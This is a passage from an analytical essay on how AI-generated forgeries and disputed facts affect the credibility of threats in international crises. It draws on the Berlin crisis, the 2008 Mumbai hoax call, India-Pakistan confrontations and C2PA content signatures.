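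Researchers would also need to ask whether participants remembered the correction and believed it, since otherwise they could not tell the video's continued influence from disbelief in the correction. They should repeat the questions after a few days and again after several weeks. Some participants could receive a correction that also explained who had made the video and why, to test whether the explanation reduces the remaining anger.

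If about half of the participants approve of the leader, such an experiment would need roughly 780 people in each of the four main groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point increase in the penalty, and about 3,100 in each to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point increase. The groups in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment had between 34 and 48 people.

Choosing the countries is harder. An invented rival would bring back the problem of a fake video inside a fictional story. A real rival would make the answers more meaningful, but if the theory is right, telling participants afterwards that the atrocity never happened would not fully undo the harm. Researchers could reduce that risk by using a forgery that had already circulated widely, although some participants would have seen it before.

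## What rival governments rely on

A leader's public threat reaches both the leader's own public and the rival government, and a fabrication can confuse one without confusing the other. For example, a fake ultimatum may alarm millions of voters while the rival's foreign ministry ignores it, because the rival's ambassador has already asked the leader's government and learned that it is fake.

### Sources outside the media

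Governments can learn about a rival without relying on public media. An embassy can ask officials whether a statement is genuine and whether they stand by it. Hotlines let leaders or commanders question each other directly, as Indian and Pakistani officers did in May 2025. A third government can carry messages between two that are not speaking. Intercepted communications may show what a rival's officials tell one another in private, while satellites, radar and observers near the border show whether its troops are moving.

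Some of this evidence is no longer secret. Time magazine reported that when Biden administration officials released intelligence, they combined secrets with commercial satellite images. Governments without their own satellites can buy such images to check part of what the officials claimed.

All of these sources can mislead. Diplomats lie, intercepts are incomplete, and troops on exercise can look like troops about to attack. But to deceive a government that uses all of them, a forger has to corrupt several at once or act before anyone has time to compare them.

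### What changed minds in the White House

The best evidence on which sources matter comes from the Berlin crisis of 1958–1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of the city. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) analysed more than 18,000 declassified American documents. About 4,000 of these recorded private Soviet and East German statements to American diplomats, nearly 11,000 recorded public statements such as speeches and broadcasts, and the rest came from the White House.

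Katagiri and Min labelled about 1,900 passages by hand and used them to train a statistical model, which estimated whether each remaining passage expressed Soviet resolve or American concern about it. They also counted hostile acts reported in the New York Times. They compared the acts and statements week by week with the number of White House documents that expressed concern.

| One additional signal in a week | Long-run rise in White House documents expressing concern |
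|---|---|
| Hostile act | 12 to 15% |
| Private threat from a senior official | 5 to 8% |
| Public threat from a senior official | 2 to 3%, not distinguishable from zero |

Audience-cost theory predicts that public threats should be more convincing than private ones. Katagiri and Min attribute the opposite result to greater noise in public statements. Soviet leaders used these statements to address their own citizens, their allies and several foreign governments, so the statements varied more in how threatening they were. A private message could be aimed at one reader. In October 1961 President Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that their secret letters could be "free from the polemics of the 'cold war' debate".

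If other governments behave as the White House did, forged public statements would corrupt the source that matters least to them. But the study measures correlation, which does not prove causation. When Soviet leaders made the same threat publicly and privately, it would also be hard to tell which version had an effect. And because the study averages over thousands of statements, it could miss the influence of a single public ultimatum.

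Politicians do respond to a public commitment when shown one. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon's *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports an experiment in which both tying hands and sinking costs affected how members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, judged a leader's resolve. This is compatible with the evidence from the Berlin crisis, because participants in the experiment read one clear signal, whereas officials during the crisis had to find it among thousands.

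Leaders may also be easier to mislead than their intelligence agencies. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) covers how American leaders under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union, and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany. Leaders gave weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side, while intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities. A convincing video is also vivid, so it might impress a president more than an analyst. This extrapolates from the study, which concerned long-term intentions and left out public threats made in crises.

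### Why the other side's public still matters

A government that knows what a rival leader said must still work out what the leader's public believes. If many voters think the threat was a deepfake, the leader's audience cost shrinks. In the earlier illustration, a cost of 16 prevented bluffing but a cost of 10 did not. The challenger needs to know which of the two it faces, and it can overestimate or underestimate the cost.

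Suppose that fabrication has confused the defender's public and reduced the cost to 10, but challengers still think it is 16. They believe every threat, so all the unresolved defenders bluff, and cautious challengers leave them alone. Challengers miss some easy gains through this mistake, but war still occurs in 16 per cent of crises.

Now suppose the public is not confused and the penalty for retreating is still 16, but challengers think it has fallen to 10. They test half of all threats, as they would if some defenders were bluffing. But every threat is genuine, because a bluff would lose 3 on average (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 16), so war occurs in 20 per cent of crises. If challengers thought the public would not punish a retreat at all, they would ignore every threat and war would occur in 40 per cent. A rival that overestimates the confusion of the other side's voters is therefore more dangerous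 than one that fails to notice it.

Public opinion can also affect decisions directly. *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* describes an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament considered a crisis and received randomly varied information about what the public wanted. They were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected serious consequences for defying public opinion. An adversary trying to predict their choice would need to know whether the Israeli public favoured force.

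Secret sources give governments little help in judging foreign public opinion. Analysts can use satellite images to count tanks, but not to find out whether voters remember a promise. Governments learn about foreign publics largely from polls, the press, demonstrations and social media, and people can fake all of these or dismiss them as fake. In March 2026 President Trump said that images of 250,000 Iranians rallying for their new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, were "totally AI generated" and that the event had never happened. Reuters and many other news organisations had published photographs of crowds in Tehran after Khamenei's appointment, according to *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai 2026). Trump did not say which reports he meant, and the figure of 250,000 may well have been false. But someone who dismissed all the pictures would underestimate how much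 support Iran's government had for continuing the war.

Governments can establish what a leader said without relying on public media, but they still need public evidence to estimate the penalty for going back on it, so their other sources only partly protect them from fabrication. Some governments may not try to estimate that penalty. The historical studies of audience costs found that authoritarian leaders often paid little attention to the other side's voters, and fabricated evidence can't distort an estimate a government never makes.

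### The hoax call of 2008

Messages sent through private channels can also be forged, even without AI. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against those responsible.

On 5 December, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported what followed. Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert, and fighters patrolled with live ammunition. The government sent a special plane to Delhi to bring home its foreign minister, and a security official talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, rang Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the threat, and he replied that he had not. The tension eased late on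 29 November, about 24 hours after the threatening call.

Pakistan did not at first accept that the call was a hoax. Its information minister said the call came from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). India suggested that someone had manipulated the caller ID. A year later, Dawn named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had supposedly used a mobile phone in his prison cell in Karachi.

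The call reached Zardari because his staff skipped the usual checks. They should have taken the number and the message, consulted the foreign ministry and the Indian high commission, and then called back. The same caller also tried to reach Rice, but American screening stopped him. Calling back on a known number would work equally well against a cloned voice because it does not depend on anyone hearing the difference.

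Verification can also add to the confusion. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* describes American diplomatic cables about one such case. According to the cables, an Indian foreign ministry official told the Americans on 1 December that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her the same day, and she corrected herself on 3 December. The American ambassador thought the official had seen notes for a possible call and assumed it had taken place.

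The hoax, which needed only a telephone and a plausible voice, is the closest known case to a forged threat changing a nuclear-armed state's military behaviour. However, it happened at an unusually tense moment, and Pakistan might have raised its alert without it.

### A false headline and a cloned voice

In December 2016 the website AWD News reported in a headline that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops to Syria. On 23 December Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a nuclear state too".

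Israel's defence ministry said nobody had made the threat, as Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) reports. The story was easy to check because it attributed the words to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left office in May 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear threat against Israel* (2016).

*Fake News, Real Consequences*, published by NTI, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, uses the episode to argue that false information can fool decision-makers as well as the public. It fooled Asif, a senior minister, but he replied with a tweet, and there is no sign that Pakistan changed the readiness of its forces. A minister can post a warning alone in seconds, whereas moving weapons involves other people, some of whom may ask where the information came from.

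In mid-June 2025, someone posing as Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, privately contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, according to Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025). The impostor sent texts and left voicemails in an AI-generated imitation of Rubio's voice.

On 3 July, the State Department warned all its embassies and consulates about an impostor using AI to pose as Marco Rubio. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). The department was worried mainly about officials giving away information. Someone had earlier impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, apparently after getting into the contacts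 on her phone.

Baig, a researcher in Islamabad writing for the Lowy Institute, sees the Rubio case as a warning of what could happen if impostors targeted officials with access to nuclear controls. So far, the case is better evidence that forgers can reach foreign ministers than that they can deceive them. The attempt also came in an ordinary month. The attack on Mumbai led Zardari's staff to bypass the procedure in 2008, and a cloned voice would be most useful during a similar crisis. Conducting diplomacy over commercial messaging apps makes the forger's task easier, because a new number or account does not necessarily look suspicious.

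### Minutes to judge a nuclear attack

The Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) warns that forged evidence could lead a leader to start a nuclear war. The United States and Russia both keep nuclear forces ready to launch once they detect incoming missiles. An intercontinental missile arrives within half an hour, so a leader may have only minutes to decide whether an attack is real. An American president can order a launch without consulting anyone, and nobody can recall a missile once it is launched.

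In those minutes, officials compare the warning with other evidence, including satellite data, foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media. Dumbacher argues that a fake video could therefore influence the process meant to catch false alarms. It could also bypass the officials if the president sees it on a phone. Dumbacher suggests that a leader who had watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

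A video of missile launches would be more dangerous if officials already suspected an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they think the video is ten times as likely to appear if an attack is under way as if it is not. If their sensors detect nothing and they put the chance of an attack at 0.1 per cent, the video raises their estimate only to about 1 per cent. If a faulty sensor has already led them to put the chance at 20 per cent, the same video raises it to about 71 per cent.

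A further check can undo most of the damage. If a second sensor that misses only one real attack in 20 detects nothing, the chance of a real attack falls from 71 to 11 per cent. But the second source has to be independent. An officer who reports an attack after seeing the same video adds no evidence, although the report may look like confirmation.

Deepfakes are most dangerous when they coincide with a false alarm, and false alarms do happen during crises. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes one from the Cuban Missile Crisis. A bear climbing into a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region, and an airfield in Wisconsin sounded the wrong alarm, which signalled that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before interceptors armed with nuclear weapons took off.

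A forger would find it hard to time a video to coincide with an accidental false alarm from sensors. A state could try to cause the false alarm by interfering with the sensors, but a state able to do that would have little need for a deepfake. During a crisis, however, so many fakes may be circulating that one fits a false alarm by chance.

Dumbacher acknowledges that an American president can wait until after a strike has landed, because enough American weapons would survive to retaliate. She therefore argues that accuracy should come before speed, and suggests requiring time for intelligence staff to validate the evidence, or consultation with congressional leaders before any first strike. She would also allow only verified, unaltered data in emergency conference calls. A government whose weapons might not survive a first strike has more reason to hurry and would find such rules harder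 to accept.

### Do the checks work?

In March 2026, describing the war with Iran, Trump said he had seen footage of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln apparently burning and had called a general, who told him that nobody had fired a bullet at it. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026) quotes the exchange. By his account, the fake footage worried him enough to ask about it, but one telephone call corrected the false impression.

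The check was unusually easy because the ship was American. Evidence about an adversary takes longer to verify, and leaders can also wrongly dismiss real evidence as fake. Trump also said that the Iranian "kamikaze boats" shown in the media did not exist. According to Cai, Reuters had verified images from the Iraqi port of Basra in which boats carrying explosives appeared to attack two fuel tankers. At least one crew member died. Outsiders cannot tell whether Trump believed what he said or found it convenient. Either way, his commanders presumably knew about the boats.

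*Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025) looks to institutions rather than digital tools for protection against deepfakes. The cases mostly support this. Staff in Washington stopped the hoax caller by following a procedure, and he got through in Islamabad after staff there ignored one, so neither outcome depended on analysing a recording.

There seems to be no documented case, in the fighting of 2025 and 2026 or earlier, of a deepfake causing a government to go to war or escalate one. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because records of the relevant meetings are mostly secret, and cheap, convincing video is only a year or two old. Suppose good fakes had circulated in ten serious crises. Even if they had a one-in-four chance of causing escalation in each crisis, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that they caused none.

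War games could help fill the gap, since they put experienced people under pressure without risking a war. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a war game in which 214 national security experts handled a crisis between the United States and China. The study compared their decisions with those of language models and did not test forged media. The Washington Times (2024) reports on an exercise in which former American officials and others faced deepfakes, but the setting was an election. The fakes spread widely before anyone debunked them.

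Research on intelligence analysts comes closer to the task of judging a suspicious clip. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, asked 74 analysts and 175 other people to rate information that varied in how reliable its source was and how credible its content seemed. These two qualities conflict when a deepfake looks convincing but its source is unknown. A useful war game would give officials such a clip during a crisis between states, and vary how long they had to decide and whether they could telephone the other side.

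### Moving to signals that are harder to forge

If public threats become less believable, governments could rely more on mobilisations, deployments and exercises. Anyone can fake a video of tanks near a border, but a rival with satellites can look for the tanks. The Berlin documents suggest that governments already pay most attention to acts.

The change has a price even when it works. In the earlier illustration, a convincing mobilisation cost a resolved defender 6, whereas a public threat cost it nothing. Suppose that such a defender gains 15 whenever it avoids an attack, and that challengers dismiss a share *d* of genuine threats as fabrications. Cautious challengers make up 60 per cent of the total, so the defender loses an average of 0.6 × 15 × *d*, or 9*d*, by relying on words. Mobilising is better only when

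9*d* > 6, which is the same as *d* > 2/3.

A defender would therefore keep making speeches even if challengers dismissed half of them, although war would then occur in 28 per cent of crises instead of 16 per cent. The defender has no reason to count the harm those wars do to challengers. If avoiding an attack were worth 30, the defender would switch from speeches to acts once challengers dismissed a third of its threats. Governments should thus be quickest to replace words with acts when they have the most to lose from war.

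Deployments also wear out people and equipment. The USS Abraham Lincoln spent more than 260 days away during the war with Iran, and PBS News' *Trump says USS Lincoln's deployment was 'not nearly long enough'* describes growing concern about supplies and the crew's mental health. A carrier sent as a signal rather than to fight would face similar limits in a long crisis. Smaller states may have no spare forces to send at all.

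A leader can issue a warning within minutes, but moving an army may take weeks. In a crisis as short as the one between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a government can raise the alert level of forces already in place but has time for little else.

The greatest disadvantage is that a rival may see the movement correctly but misunderstand it. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said publicly that the Soviet Union would impose a ceasefire alone if the United States did not join it. President Nixon's administration responded by putting American forces worldwide on high alert. The alert was real and widely reported, but it puzzled the Soviet leadership. Katagiri and Min, drawing on earlier historical work, write that many in Moscow thought Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal, while others underestimated how serious the alert was.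 The Soviet leadership would probably have mobilised more forces if Brezhnev had not opposed it.

Private messages settled the confrontation. A military alert can show that a government is prepared to fight, but not what it would fight over or how the other side could prevent the fighting. A government that signals with troops therefore still needs to send messages, and an ambassador can deliver them in person without exposing them to voice cloning or rumours on social media.

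Mobilisation may also make restraint harder to believe. Troops who can defend a border can often attack across it, and a rival that fears an attack may want to strike before the troops are ready. Sending them home takes time and is just as visible. A leader who regrets a speech may be able to be vague about what it meant or claim the recording is fake, but neither excuse is much use once the rival has satellite images of the troops.

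## Whether blurred facts can help leaders step back

An excuse for backing down can prevent a war. If voters cannot tell what a leader promised or what a rival did, the leader's threats are less believable, but the leader can also back down more easily. Believable threats do not guarantee a stable crisis, because a determined rival may believe a threat and still attack. The leader who made the threat may then fight only because retreat has become too damaging.

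### How a weaker penalty can prevent wars

In the earlier example with an audience cost of 16, unresolved defenders stay silent and war occurs in 16 per cent of crises. They would lose 20 by fighting, so they would never choose it over retreat.

If an unresolved defender instead loses 12 by fighting and the other numbers stay the same, the result is lock-in, as in the earlier case where the loss from war was 14. An unresolved defender now gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average by making a threat, so every defender makes one and fights if attacked. War occurs in 40 of every 100 crises, and in 24 of those wars the defender would have given up the prize if it had never made a threat.

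Suppose that doubts about the public record then reduce the expected audience cost to 10, as would happen if the defender had a 3-in-8 chance of successfully disowning the threat. Unresolved defenders would then prefer retreat to war, and some of them would bluff. Threats would be less credible, but war would occur in 20 per cent of crises, which is half as often as before and matches the original illustration at that cost.

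This peace is worse for defenders. Under lock-in, they keep the prize without a fight in 60 of every 100 crises and never surrender it peacefully. With the weaker penalty, they keep it without a fight in only 40 and surrender it peacefully in another 40.

The same fall in the audience cost can also cause wars, depending on the other numbers.

| Situation | War with an audience cost of 16 | War with an audience cost of 10 |
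|---|---|---|
| Fighting costs an unresolved defender 12 | 40% | 20% |
| Fighting costs 12, and 60% of defenders are resolved instead of 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Fighting costs 12, and 10% of challengers are determined instead of 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Fighting costs 20, as in the original illustration | 16% | 20% |

When fighting costs 20, there is no lock-in to undo, so a lower penalty only encourages bluffing. Lock-in keeps the peace well when few challengers are determined, because nearly every challenger avoids a defender certain to fight. With 40 per cent of defenders resolved, the lower penalty prevents wars only if more than 20 per cent of challengers are determined.

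The benefit also disappears if the penalty keeps falling. At an audience cost of 5, war occurs in about 27 per cent of crises, and at zero in 40 per cent, as often as under lock-in. In this example, war is least likely when the penalty is just under 12, which is too small to lock a leader in but large enough to discourage some bluffing. Sawada and colleagues likewise find that audience costs can raise the risk of war when they are too large or too small.

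An escape route prevents the most wars when challengers do not expect it. If they believe defenders are locked into their threats, only determined challengers attack. If defenders who lack resolve then discover that they can disown their threats for a penalty of 10, they retreat, and war occurs in only 16 per cent of crises. Once challengers learn to expect such escapes, they test more threats, and the figure rises to 20 per cent.

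Historians have found few leaders for whom retreat was worse than war, so weakening the penalty for retreat may prevent few wars. The argument is strongest for leaders who have made an explicit promise, face an angry public and expect fairly small losses from war.

### Threats and battles hidden from the public

Leaders can also avoid lock-in by making their threats in private. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, modelled a crisis in which the target of a threat also has a domestic audience. A public threat commits the leader who makes it, but it also makes giving way humiliating for the target. A private threat is less believable, but the target can yield without its public finding out. Kurizaki concludes that a private threat can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

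In the earlier example of an angry public, the challenger attacked if it put the chance of a fight below 0.5 + *d*/20, where *d* was the political penalty for doing nothing. Suppose a public threat convinces the challenger that a fight is 70 per cent likely, but also exposes the challenger's leader to a penalty of 6 for giving way. The threshold is then 80 per cent, so the challenger attacks. A private threat might convince it only that a fight is 60 per cent likely, but with no public penalty the threshold is 50 per cent, so it holds back.

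Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute between the United States and Britain, acting for Canada, over Alaska's border. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that he would impose the American version of the border if a tribunal failed to agree. The British judge on the tribunal then sided with the Americans on most points. Britain gave up most of its claim without publicly yielding to a threat.

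Governments sometimes hide the fighting as well. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots for two years during the Korean War. American officials knew and also worked to keep the secret, as Arbitter (2020) recounts in *Book Review*. The political scientist Austin Carson studied this case in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and later in a book, *Secret Wars*. According to Lawfare, the American government kept the fighting secret until it declassified its intelligence documents about half a century later.

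Carson's explanation is that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. *Secret Wars* (Shulsky, 2019), a review of Carson's book, describes two ways secrecy helped. It kept hawkish publics from demanding victory whatever the consequences, and it let each government signal to the other that it did not want a wider war. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, President Truman would have found it much harder to leave the Soviet Union alone.

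India did something similar in 1999, after Pakistani troops seized mountain posts near Kargil, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Defense One's *India’s and Pakistan’s Lies Thwarted a War* (2019) recounts that India first mistook the intruders for militants and kept calling them that in public after learning they were soldiers. The fiction later let Pakistan's prime minister withdraw the troops without publicly humiliating his army chief. India's government had its own reasons to maintain the fiction, since an election was near and it had recently begun a peace process with Pakistan.

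These cases support ambiguity only when the rival governments know the basic facts. According to Preble's summary of Carson, warring governments usually know who is involved, and the secrecy mostly applies to the public. Washington could interpret Soviet concealment as restraint only because it knew that the pilots were Soviet. Fabricated media can mislead governments as well as the public, and a misled government may miss the other side's restraint or believe in an attack that never happened.

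### India and Pakistan, 2016 and 2019

Two confrontations over Kashmir suggest how much a government can achieve by disputing the facts. In September 2016 militants killed 19 soldiers at an Indian army base in Uri. India announced that its special forces had raided militant camps across the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and that it planned no further operations. Pakistan said that no raid had taken place, which left it nothing to avenge, and took foreign ambassadors to the area to support its denial. The Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* concludes that the denial kept the incident from becoming a crisis and spared Pakistan's leaders public pressure to respond.

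On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. On 26 February India bombed what it described as the group's training camp near the town of Balakot, its first air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971. Pakistan sent up its own aircraft the next day, and in the air battle that followed it shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured the pilot, Abhinandan Varthaman.

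The two governments agreed on little else. *The 2019 Pulwama Crisis and India-Pakistan Deterrence Stability in the New Era* (Kurita, 2023) compares their accounts with other evidence.

| Event | India's account | Pakistan's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian strike near Balakot, 26 February | It killed a large number of militants | It killed nobody | Satellite images raised doubts that the bombs had hit the camp |
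| Pakistani strike in Kashmir, 27 February | Indian aircraft stopped an attack on a military site | Pakistan's pilots missed on purpose | India's air chief later said that the strike was basically meant to reduce tension |
| Air battle, 27 February | India lost one aircraft and shot down an F-16 | Pakistan shot down two aircraft and lost none | Foreign analysts think that the MiG-21 was the only loss |

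Some observers hoped that the conflicting stories would end the crisis. Alyssa Ayres, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that uncertainty about what had happened at Balakot would let Pakistan issue an angry statement and stand down. Pakistan retaliated instead, even though it said the Indian bombs had done no damage.

Unlike in 2016, both governments now acknowledged that Indian aircraft had crossed the line and dropped bombs, so Pakistan could dispute the damage but not the attack. Pakistan's denial in 2016 had helped to avoid a confrontation then, but it made the next one harder to contain. Kurita writes that Pakistan's failure to hit back in 2016 made India more confident that it could strike without setting off an escalation, and that Pakistan feared a second failure would confirm this.

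The captured pilot then became the centre of the crisis. ThePrint's *India and Pakistan have lost control of the story*, a column written while Pakistan held him, argued that incompatible stories lower the risk of war as long as each government concentrates on reassuring its own public. India could not explain away the capture, which put its government under pressure to escalate.

India reportedly threatened to fire missiles at Pakistan, and Pakistan reportedly promised to fire more in return. BASIC's *Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* (2024) suggests that this may have been the most dangerous moment, if the reports are true. But Reuters put the number of threatened Indian missiles at six, India's envoy to Pakistan put it at nine, and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi put it at twelve in a campaign speech. An Indian newspaper reported that India denied preparing any attack.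 Kurita cannot rule out that one or both governments spread the story to draw in foreign mediators.

Pakistan released Varthaman on 1 March, and the crisis ended. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, called the release a gesture of peace, while Modi suggested to voters that his own threats had forced it. Nobody disputed that the pilot had gone home. Both leaders could claim success by giving different reasons for the release, and neither needed false evidence to do so.

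Stopping does not seem to have hurt Modi politically. India did not retaliate for Pakistan's strike, and his party increased its majority in the general election that spring. The claims of success at Balakot and in the air probably helped. But both governments had been limiting the violence before those claims could have had much effect. India avoided Pakistani military targets, and Pakistan fired from its own side of the line. American and other diplomats also pressed for the pilot's release. The false claims are therefore more likely to have made stopping easier than to have caused it.

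The evidence from May 2025, when both governments again claimed victory, is no stronger. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials. Several said these claims had let each side stop without appearing to back down, but McClafferty reports no evidence that this was decisive.

### What an invented victory costs later

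A government that tells its public it has won an easy victory may have to produce a bigger one next time. Defense One warned in March 2019 that Indians who overestimated their air force would have unreasonable expectations of future strikes. India's responses have grown. It announced a ground raid just across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed a target in Pakistan proper in 2019, and struck Pakistani airbases with missiles in 2025. Cervasio and Wheeler (2025) observe in *Restraint at Risk* that since 2019 each crisis has set a more dangerous threshold for military action on both sides.

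This pattern has other possible causes. The Pulwama bombing was deadlier than the attack at Uri and would probably have led to a stronger response anyway, and India was also acquiring more accurate missiles. But Kurita partly blames earlier boasts. Modi's government had said that the 2016 raid curbed terrorism, so after a worse attack it had to respond more forcefully.

Invented victories are more dangerous if officials come to believe them. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If each is convinced it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects $55 from war, and no division of $100 would give both that much. Once each puts its own chance of winning above 70 per cent, no peaceful settlement is acceptable to both.

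Officials in India and Pakistan drew opposite lessons from 2019. The Stimson Center's *Three Years After Balakot* quotes India's air chief as saying that Balakot proved air power could be used while keeping escalation under control. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who had long run Pakistan's nuclear planning, said Pakistan's nuclear weapons had stopped India from going beyond "a single unsuccessful airstrike". If both men meant what they said, each side entered the next crisis more confident than the evidence justified.

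A boast can also provoke the rival. After Balakot, Modi and his advisers said that India had established a "new normal" by bombing Pakistan freely. According to the Nautilus Institute, this put Pakistan's leaders under immense pressure to retaliate, since silence would have seemed to confirm the claim. In the model, a boast that makes it easier for one leader to stop can raise the other's penalty for doing nothing, *d*.

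Incompatible victory stories are therefore safest when neither public hears much of the other side's. During the fighting in May 2025, India ordered X to block access in India to some 8,000 accounts, many belonging to Pakistanis, after blocking Pakistani news channels on YouTube. Al Majalla's *How India and Pakistan can pull back from the brink* (2025) described such divided media as a possible way out, because each government could claim victory to its own people. But the same censorship makes it harder for citizens to discover when their own government's claims are false.

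### What AI adds to official falsehood

Governments can lie about a battle without AI. India offered its public no proof of the deaths at Balakot, and supporters on both sides shared old photographs and, in at least one case, pictures from a video game as evidence. A government could now release realistic fake footage of burning buildings. That might make a false claim last longer, but commercial satellite images could still expose the claim, as they did in 2019. Many people believed the Indian claim without such footage, so a leader trying to step back from a conflict would gain little by adding it.

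AI may be more useful for hiding an event than for inventing one. The Soviet and American governments could conceal air battles over Korea because they controlled most of the evidence. Today a bystander might post a video of a downed pilot within minutes. If people know that such videos are easy to fake, a government that does not want to retaliate can dismiss a real one. It would then regain some of the secrecy that governments have lost because of phones and satellites. Pakistan denied a commando raid in 2016, and a government in its position might now try to deny an air strike that people had filmed.

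A denial can keep the peace only if the attacker accepts it, or at least doesn't produce better evidence against it. In 2016 India wanted public credit for its raid but no further fighting, so it could tolerate Pakistan's denial. An attacker that wants to humiliate its rival will keep publishing proof.

Forgeries by other people are a greater problem, because nobody designs them to help both leaders stop. In May 2025, fake videos showed Modi and his home minister apologising to Pakistan, and Pakistan's prime minister admitting defeat. Such a video might satisfy the supposed winner's public, but if it reaches the other country, it gives the leader there a reason to prove he was not beaten. Governments may also be unable to stop falsehoods that favour them. A women journalists' network quoted by the Reuters Institute said that several media outlets ignored the Indian government's corrections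 of false footage.

A fake video of Varthaman's murder could have done great harm on the night of 27 February 2019. India had reportedly told Pakistan that it would escalate if he did not come home safely. Pakistan could have shown him alive, but many viewers may reject such proof, as Netanyahu found in 2026. India's government would also have had to decide whether to believe Pakistan's proof while the Indian public demanded revenge.

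Even leaders who benefit from confusion about the fighting need their rivals to know that they intend to stop. In 2016 India claimed success and said the operation was over. In 2019 Pakistan's foreign ministry said it was prepared to escalate but did not intend to. In each case the rival could ignore the boast, but it had to know that the promise of restraint was genuine.

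## Ways of proving that a statement is genuine

Exposing fakes limits the harm from forgery, but it does little to help a leader whose genuine warning isn't believed, or a government whose rival later denies having made a promise. In those cases, people need evidence of where the statement came from.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature came from the private key and that nobody has changed the signed data since.

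The main system for signing media is C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, in which Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part. It attaches "content credentials" to a file. For a president's video address, the process would be:

1. The camera or editing software records how and when it made the video, what edits followed and whether they involved AI.
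2. The software computes a hash of the video, a short code that changes if the video changes, and adds it to the record.
3. The software signs the record with a private key. A certificate from an outside authority identifies the holder of that key.
4. The signed record, called a manifest, travels with the video file.
5. A platform or checking website recomputes the hash, tests the signature and checks the certificate against a list of trusted signers.

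According to *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, trust in a credential depends on the signer's identity. But the signer is normally the company that supplied the camera or software. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an additional element that lets a person or organisation prove their part in making the file. Without it, a valid credential on an ultimatum might show only whose software produced the video.

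*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, points out that a valid credential does not make the content true. A bluffer can sign a threat as easily as a resolved leader can. A camera can also sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional, but as of December 2026 the service covers only still images.

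A signature makes a statement harder to disown, because the leader would have to claim that someone had stolen or misused the key. In the earlier illustration with a penalty of 16, a 3-in-8 chance of disowning a threat raised the share of crises ending in war from 16 to 20 per cent. If signing reduced that chance to 1 in 20, the expected penalty would be 15.2, leaders would no longer gain by bluffing, and war would again occur in 16 per cent of crises.

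But signing also makes it harder for a defender to back down. If an unresolved defender would lose only 12 by fighting, it will fight rather than take an expected penalty of 15.2 for backing down, and war occurs in 40 per cent of crises instead of 20 per cent.

Signatures could be particularly useful for private promises, which voice cloning has made easier to deny. A leader who follows a telephone call with a signed text gives the rival evidence that it can publish if the leader breaks the promise.

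### Why a missing signature proves little

Most people who see a video on social media never see its credentials, because uploading usually removes them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight major platforms, and all of them removed the marker that identified it as synthetic, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a description that viewers had to open. Credentials can also disappear before anyone uploads the file. The Decoder found that the download button in OpenAI's Sora kept them, but that right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved a copy without them.

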